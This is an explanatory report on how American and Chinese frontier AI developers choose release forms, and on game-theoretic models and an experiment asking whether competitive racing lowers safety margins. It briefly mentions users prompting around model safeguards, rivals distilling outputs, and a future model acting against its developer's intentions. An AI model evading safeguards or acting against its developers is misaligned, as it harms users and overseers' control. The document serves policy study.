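# How American and Chinese AI developers decide when and to whom to release their strongest models, and whether competition makes them less safe

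## How frontier models are released and who competes to release them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ten companies, five American and five Chinese, build most of them. Once a company has finished such a model, it must decide whether to release it to every customer at once, to a gradually widening group, to a few approved users, or to anyone who wants to download a copy. The decision affects safety, because a model that helps a bank's engineers find a flaw in their software can also help a thief find it. It also affects income, because customers tend to choose the best model. Many researchers fear that competition pushes developers to release sooner and check less, while others doubt it. Much depends on how far a developer can reverse each form of release.

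### Forms of release

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A proprietary model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems whose weights, code and training data are all public. As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, but the developer has less control over its risks. Frontier developers today mostly use five forms of release.

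The most closed form of release is internal use, in which only the developer's own staff run the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal model read its private code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. The developer can log everything and switch the model off at will. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses or has to tell them. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires quarterly summaries of internal use but provides no independent way to verify them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use these models to automate AI research. A company that withholds a model from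 the public may therefore still be using it to build the next one.

Restricted release opens a model to users whom the developer or a government has approved, with no promise of general availability. Anthropic chose this form in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, tighten a filter overnight or cut off a user. It cannot be sure who sits at the approved user's keyboard, since people share screens and passwords. A related arrangement, trusted access, gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this to security professionals, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

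In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups, with time between stages to find and fix problems. The last stage may be a paid service or a public download, so the term describes the timing of a release more than its openness. The developer can stop before the next stage, unless the model leaks first. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

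General availability means that any customer who accepts the developer's terms can use the model, either through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can still track accounts, limit the rate of requests, replace the model with a corrected version or withdraw it. But it cannot take back the answers users have already received. Some users will have used prompts to get around the model's safeguards, and a rival may have trained its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that hosted access also has drawbacks for users, since the provider may see their prompts and its prices or eligibility rules may shut them out.

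Developers who release a model's weights can no longer see who runs it, force updates on the copies or recall them, and competent users can strip out the safeguards. In return, researchers can examine the model directly and businesses can keep their data on their own machines. Licences and hardware can still limit use. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence with limited commercial terms (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, and running it at home takes two linked high-end Apple desktop computers. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that who can use a system depends not only on publication but also on resources, ease of use and usefulness for the task.

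### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Releasing language models in stages goes back to GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model that February. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, so it withheld the full model and published a version with 124 million parameters. The company acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of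 Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

Outside partners did much of that analysis. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. After nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

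Critics had called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model publicity from the first week. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, and others saw it as a fear-mongering PR tactic, VentureBeat reported, while some found it ironic that a nonprofit named OpenAI should close off its work. IEEE Spectrum quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calling the research "perfectly ordinary". Many other researchers in the field objected that they could not replicate or verify results from a model they did not have. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased with the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, even when they did not think this model was especially risky.

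The nine quiet months could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never dangerous. The episode does show how much the effect of a delay depends on other developers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a model of its full size. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops language models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also openly adopted staged release. By November, others had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, to give the field one complete test case, but by then delaying the last stage held back very little.

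### What staging buys

The case for staged release now rests more on software security than on fake news. An attacker who finds a flaw only has to write a working exploit and use it, while a defender has to write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. In each round, both sides attempt one step, and each side's AI model determines its probability of success. An exploit in a given round does damage d × (1 − c), where d is the harm when no users are protected and c is the share of users who have installed the patch, which stays at zero until the defender ships it. Giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender in this game and can hurt, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to the defender first does help, but the developer has to weigh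 that benefit against what it loses by delaying wider release.

A panel of language models estimated the probabilities, so the game is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Field evidence also supports that direction. Mosk found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology firms without it, and found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

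How long should defenders have? In Commey's model a head start counts only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model some other way, by theft, distillation or a competitor's release. Suppose defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts for a time τ. If both waiting times are exponential, the chance of success is

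μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline sets λ = 0.95 a year, which means attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), a one-month head start succeeds about 27% of the time and a six-month one about 74%. No head start of any length succeeds more than 81% of the time, because some attackers will find a substitute before defenders finish.

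The same reasoning is also an argument against holding models back for long. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get the capability another way. If well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction keeps the attackers ahead for longer. But casual wrongdoers usually have no substitute, and a public release gives them nearly the full benefit, so Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything. He compares four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

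The second purpose of staging is to reveal abilities that nobody foresaw, since tests find the dangers that testers thought to look for. Developers would rather discover such an ability while the model has a thousand users they can monitor than after it has reached a hundred million, and they would much rather discover it before the weights are public.

Sceptics answer that staging a release adds little when the other precautions are good. If a developer's tests reliably reveal dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin for error, and its filters and monitoring stop misuse in practice, it has little left to learn from releasing to a small group first. The same is true if the model is only slightly stronger than those already on sale. Both points are sound, so staging is most useful when a model is much stronger than existing ones or when its developer has reason to distrust its own tests. However,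 the developer usually judges whether either condition holds, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

### The developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns its money mainly by selling businesses access to its models and to tools such as the programming agent Claude Code. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. OpenAI has the largest consumer business, with about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, or about 8.5% of its weekly users. It also sells to companies and began showing ads in 2026, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports. It keeps its main GPT models proprietary but has published separate open-weight models.

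Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising. Google also sells its Gemini models through its cloud business. It keeps Gemini's weights private but publishes those of a smaller family, Gemma. Meta has changed course twice. For years it championed open weights with its Llama models. Then in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first frontier model and its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The Decoder attributed the change to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending. In October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark after all. Three days earlier it had launched Muse Wonder, a line of models for running personal and professional agents (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*).

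xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket company SpaceX, sells subscriptions to its Grok models and has published the weights of some older ones. It has a further source of income in a competitor: Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) lists it among the companies from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu became known abroad for releasing models with open weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and sells access to its hosted models at low prices. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access to its Kimi models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, sells its GLM models to businesses and public bodies, often for installation on their own machines. Alibaba earns its money from online shopping and cloud computing. It has published many of its Qwen models, which bring customers to its cloud,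 but keeps the largest for paying users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, earns its money from advertising. It runs the popular Doubao chatbot and keeps its strongest models proprietary. The Chinese state influences all five companies to differing degrees. Their best models trail the best American ones, though people measure the gap in different ways.

### Why early release pays

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in its second, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Financial Express puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as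 much as before. A developer that releases a few months late therefore misses both the sales from those months and the growth in spending that would have followed.

OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then regained momentum with new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by the broadcaster NDTV. NDTV itself counted at least ten to twelve models and variants that the big American developers launched or updated that month. Solaiman had estimated that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

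The companies have also committed to spending money they have not yet earned. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Understanding AI calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup spending on that scale. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and depends on investors who expect growth. Anthropic now also answers to public shareholders, who valued it at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

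None of these figures separates the reward for being early from the reward for being good or cheap. One even suggests that a developer can grow quickly while holding a model back. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though it kept Mythos Preview from the general public for most of that quarter. Its other models were evidently strong enough to sell without it, but a developer in second or third place may not have that advantage.

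## Why competition could lower safety: the models and an experiment

Developers benefit from releasing early, and they can usually release earlier by taking less care. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival may otherwise get ahead. It lowers safety if it cuts into a developer's safety margin, which is what the developer holds in reserve against harm: testing time, strength of safeguards, computing power spent on safety, and willingness to delay. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how this could happen. Most of these deal with building very powerful AI and contain little about releasing a finished system, so they apply to release only if a company under pressure to finish first is also under pressure to ship first.

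### How a follower lowers the leader's safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

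Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − d. By going just under that level it can expect a payoff of almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, or s(1 − e) on average. So the follower undercuts the leader whenever

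s − d > s(1 − e).

This simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only d/e, or full safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses s = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it chose s = 0.7 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to the follower and losing 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it would take the risk. At s = 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting. The follower never wins in this model, but the leader still lowers its own safety because the follower could otherwise undercut it.

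The outcome also depends on what the teams know. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

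Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team knows that it is behind and needs to take risks. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the level of enmity between teams. At the maximum level, teams that know only their own capability are at least as safe as teams that know everyone's.

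More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make it more likely that a strong team wins, and a strong team can be careful and still win.

Today's developers can test their own models and read each other's benchmark scores, so the first row of the table is mostly of theoretical interest. Later work has also qualified the finding that information is dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to field a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether the states turn out to be far apart in capability. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

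### Speed, shared danger and the prize

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be. Companies also choose how fast to go, and Gan (2026) tries to quantify that choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable.

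Two features push developers to go fast. First, a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the future earnings of all three, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Second, the developers compete for a commercial prize, which the first to arrive is most likely to win. In Gan's main case, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all are level.

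Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. Gan measures this tradeoff by the "value of a month", the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

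A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. If one rule bound all three developers, they would weigh the full hazard against the cost of earning their money a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. They would go on slowing down until another month removed less than that. A developer racing on its own account needs much more. For N developers the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

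where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (0.075) is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds, and π (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, because a month's delay improves two rivals' chances of the prize. Together they make 8.3% (8.25% before rounding), or 33 times the minimum under a common rule.

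Cutting research delays arrival by less than one might expect. If a developer takes T₀ months when it spends a share x₀ of its computing power on capability research, then with a share x it takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(T₀/12) − 1).

The square root reflects Gan's assumption that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of research, and the powers of 2 reflect research capacity that doubles every year. At a 50% share, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. 2^(18/12) is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving the share to 25% multiplies this by √2, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59, or 2^(22.1/12). The period therefore lengthens to only 22.1 months, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits.

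This is why the common rule in Gan's results looks so drastic. Racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint earnings, they use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and run a 5.8% risk. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would finish in 30 months and run a 47% risk.

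Forcing every developer to spend more on safety helps less than one might expect. When Gan raises every developer's safety share to 25%, racing developers put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%.

### How much of this depends on the assumptions

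The racing figures of 18 months and 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of developers and the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40% come from the same example. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, the size of the prize, the discount rate, and computing power that doubles every six months, then set the strength of the contest, κ, to the value that makes racing developers choose that 50% share. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that developers are racing this hard. It calculates what would follow if they were, and how much slower they would go under a common rule.

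It also estimates how much of the difference is due to the contest, but the answer depends on which cause one removes first. Suppose the prize no longer depended on speed, while each developer still ignored the hazard it imposed on others. The risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first took full account of the hazard it added, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so whichever goes first gets most of the credit. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed:

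| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At lower levels of risk, rivalry for the prize explains even less of why developers in this model go too fast. Below a risk of about 11.8% it explains nothing, because impatience and disregard for the shared hazard already push developers past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that a model of takeoff at full speed should use a higher figure.

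Delay helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. When Gan sets that progress to zero, a slower takeoff adds danger at every research share, and even a common rule would not slow developers down. People who think safety researchers can't learn much without stronger models will therefore doubt the benefit of waiting. Gan's main case assumes steady progress, in which a year of safety research cuts later hazard by almost two-thirds.

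### Restraint by one developer

If one of the three developers alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve, because the other two are still competing with each other and can still cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

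*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Its results are more hopeful about how rivals respond. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to their university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026). In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large relative to the value a developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The main case is exactly on the boundary between the two. Economists using similar assumptions therefore disagree even on whether rivals would slow down or speed up in response to a little restraint.

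In these models, more competitors tend to make the race riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Past a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says they do so because "other firms are racing". A company that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

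Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving each company more resources can reduce the danger, because the company can do more safety research alongside its capability work. Limiting companies' computing power therefore does not necessarily make them safer.

### Open publication as a brake

In Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing that pace. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would advance the whole industry, so each would face the full hazard that its research added.

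Gan presents this as an ideal case. A company that delays publication keeps a head start for the length of the delay, and keeping research private restores the reward for speed. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too. Releasing an AI model's weights falls well short of what the result requires, because a company releases them after it has finished the model, and they do not show how it trained the model or what it is working on next. The argument also concerns only the speed of development, and publishing a model does not protect against its misuse.

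### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge and institutions advance at their own steady rate, g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety.

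A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and moving in step with safety are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from them alone.
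- Above (1 − g)α, moving in step with safety remains stable and unconditional racing does not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard, 0.9, falls between them. Both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader therefore races too, though it would slow down if it expected the rival to stop after catching up.

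In the middle range, racing is the better choice only against a rival that races, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard picture of an AI race, it is better whatever the rival does. Firms in the middle range could therefore all race or all hold back, depending on what they expect their rivals to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient.

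Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues in finding that information about rivals can help firms hold back. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it, the rival can exceed their common pace and build up a lead before being noticed. When the danger is moderate, firms hold back only if this delay is short enough. The length of the delay doesn't matter when the danger is great enough that they always hold back, or so small that they never do. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to detect a rival that breaks the common pace. On this account, the growing use of strong models inside companies, where rivals and regulators can't see them, would make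 restraint harder.

The result is the best theoretical reason to doubt that competition must erode safety, but a modest one. The model has two firms, while the real frontier has ten, and its firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Safety in the model also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they cannot save money by neglecting it.

### What people did in a simulated race

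All these models assume players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

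A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair faced only one of these percentages.

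The rules make a small risk tempting. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would each be sure of 59 units. With the maximum risk set at 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival would have a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize and a 10% chance of losing it, and could expect about 99 units. If both players chose Unsafe every time, each could expect fewer than 7.

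Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk only after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, but the difference was barely statistically significant and disappeared in regressions that controlled for other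 factors.

The more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance and which is therefore more likely to pick up chance patterns. People tended to follow their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This was the most robust result, but it weakened in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others overall (p = 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold).

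The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The estimate is reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

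Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that every player faced the same competitive structure. Because no group played without a rival, the experiment can show that people responded to what their rivals did, but not that competition made them less safe. The players also risked only their own winnings, a few pounds at most, whereas the central worry about AI is harm to others. The tendency to copy a rival's risky move fits the mechanism in the models and is worth testing in a larger experiment with a comparison group.

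### Objections to the race models

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out customers, who in real markets may favor developers that take precautions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that market forces, liability law and regulation all give companies reasons to make safe products. A bank does not want to buy an AI model that leaks account details, for example, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its model. Competition can therefore improve safety where buyers are able to judge it. But the paper argues that these incentives are incomplete, so competition could still lead companies to invest too little in safety.

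Commercial incentives for safety are weakest for the largest harms. A customer can compare error rates but not the chance that a developer loses control of a future system. Fear of a catastrophe does not necessarily restrain a developer either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to AGI. If a catastrophe would harm a developer equally whether it or its rival caused it, and is equally likely either way, the expected harm is the same whether or not the developer races. The developer then races as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger does affect the decision, because firms that slow down together reduce the chance of disaster. The two models therefore differ on whether a developer thinks its own restraint would make the world safer or only change who causes the accident.

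Liability could in principle solve the problem, because a loss that falls only on the responsible developer no longer cancels out. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave no court to award damages. The experiment gives another small reason for caution about liability. Its setbacks were rather like liability because they fell only on the player who had taken the risk, but raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference.

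A related objection is that AI may not be a race with a single winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first to reach AGI gains complete dominance, but in the 2026 market OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures and still kept growing. Gan's results depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. In the main case, developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 75%. Those figures fall to 8% and 49% if the contest is half as decisive, and rise to 95% and 81% if it is twice as decisive. Nobody has directly measured how much a lead is worth. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly tend to think a small lead could become permanent, while those who expect customers to keep switching suppliers have much less reason to accept the models' gloomier results.

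The last objection is that describing AI as a race, as the models and some politicians and executives do, could undermine cooperation and encourage the corner-cutting that people fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply it to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They note that a US congressional commission recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and that President Trump speaks of AI as a contest to be won. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so an American sprint could provoke it to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that a country which takes this into account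 will often find that racing is against its own interest.

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how hostile rhetoric could make disaster more likely even if it changed nothing about the technology. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster. If rhetoric raised enmity to 1, so that each side saw the other's success as no better than a disaster, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%.

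Rhetoric explains rivalry between governments better than it explains rivalry between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell similar products to the same customers, and each would lose sales to a better model whether or not anyone called the competition a race. Companies can also invoke a race with foreign rivals to argue against regulation that would cost them money, in which case the rhetoric comes partly from commercial competition.

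## Safety policies and testing time under competition

If competition makes developers less careful, the effects should appear early in the safety commitments they publish and the time they allow for testing. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The company writes this policy itself and can change it. Outside testing also depends largely on the company's goodwill, because evaluators can study an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

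### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

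If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide information to show that they are stronger.

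The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent little harm and still inconvenience honest customers. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's intentions, because a second such model adds to the danger whatever a rival has already released. Yet the exception covers self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking. The condition about overall risk should rule out those cases, but OpenAI decides whether it is met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

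Several critics thought the clause would encourage developers to race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Other experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories. The clause does limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, because they must remain stronger than the rival's. If every developer had such a clause and followed it, none could lower its safeguards below those of the least careful company, but the others could all drop to just above that level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader lowers its safety merely because a follower could choose a lower level.

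OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary safety reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other companies use. None of the exception's special conditions apply here. A careless competitor could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the exception, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

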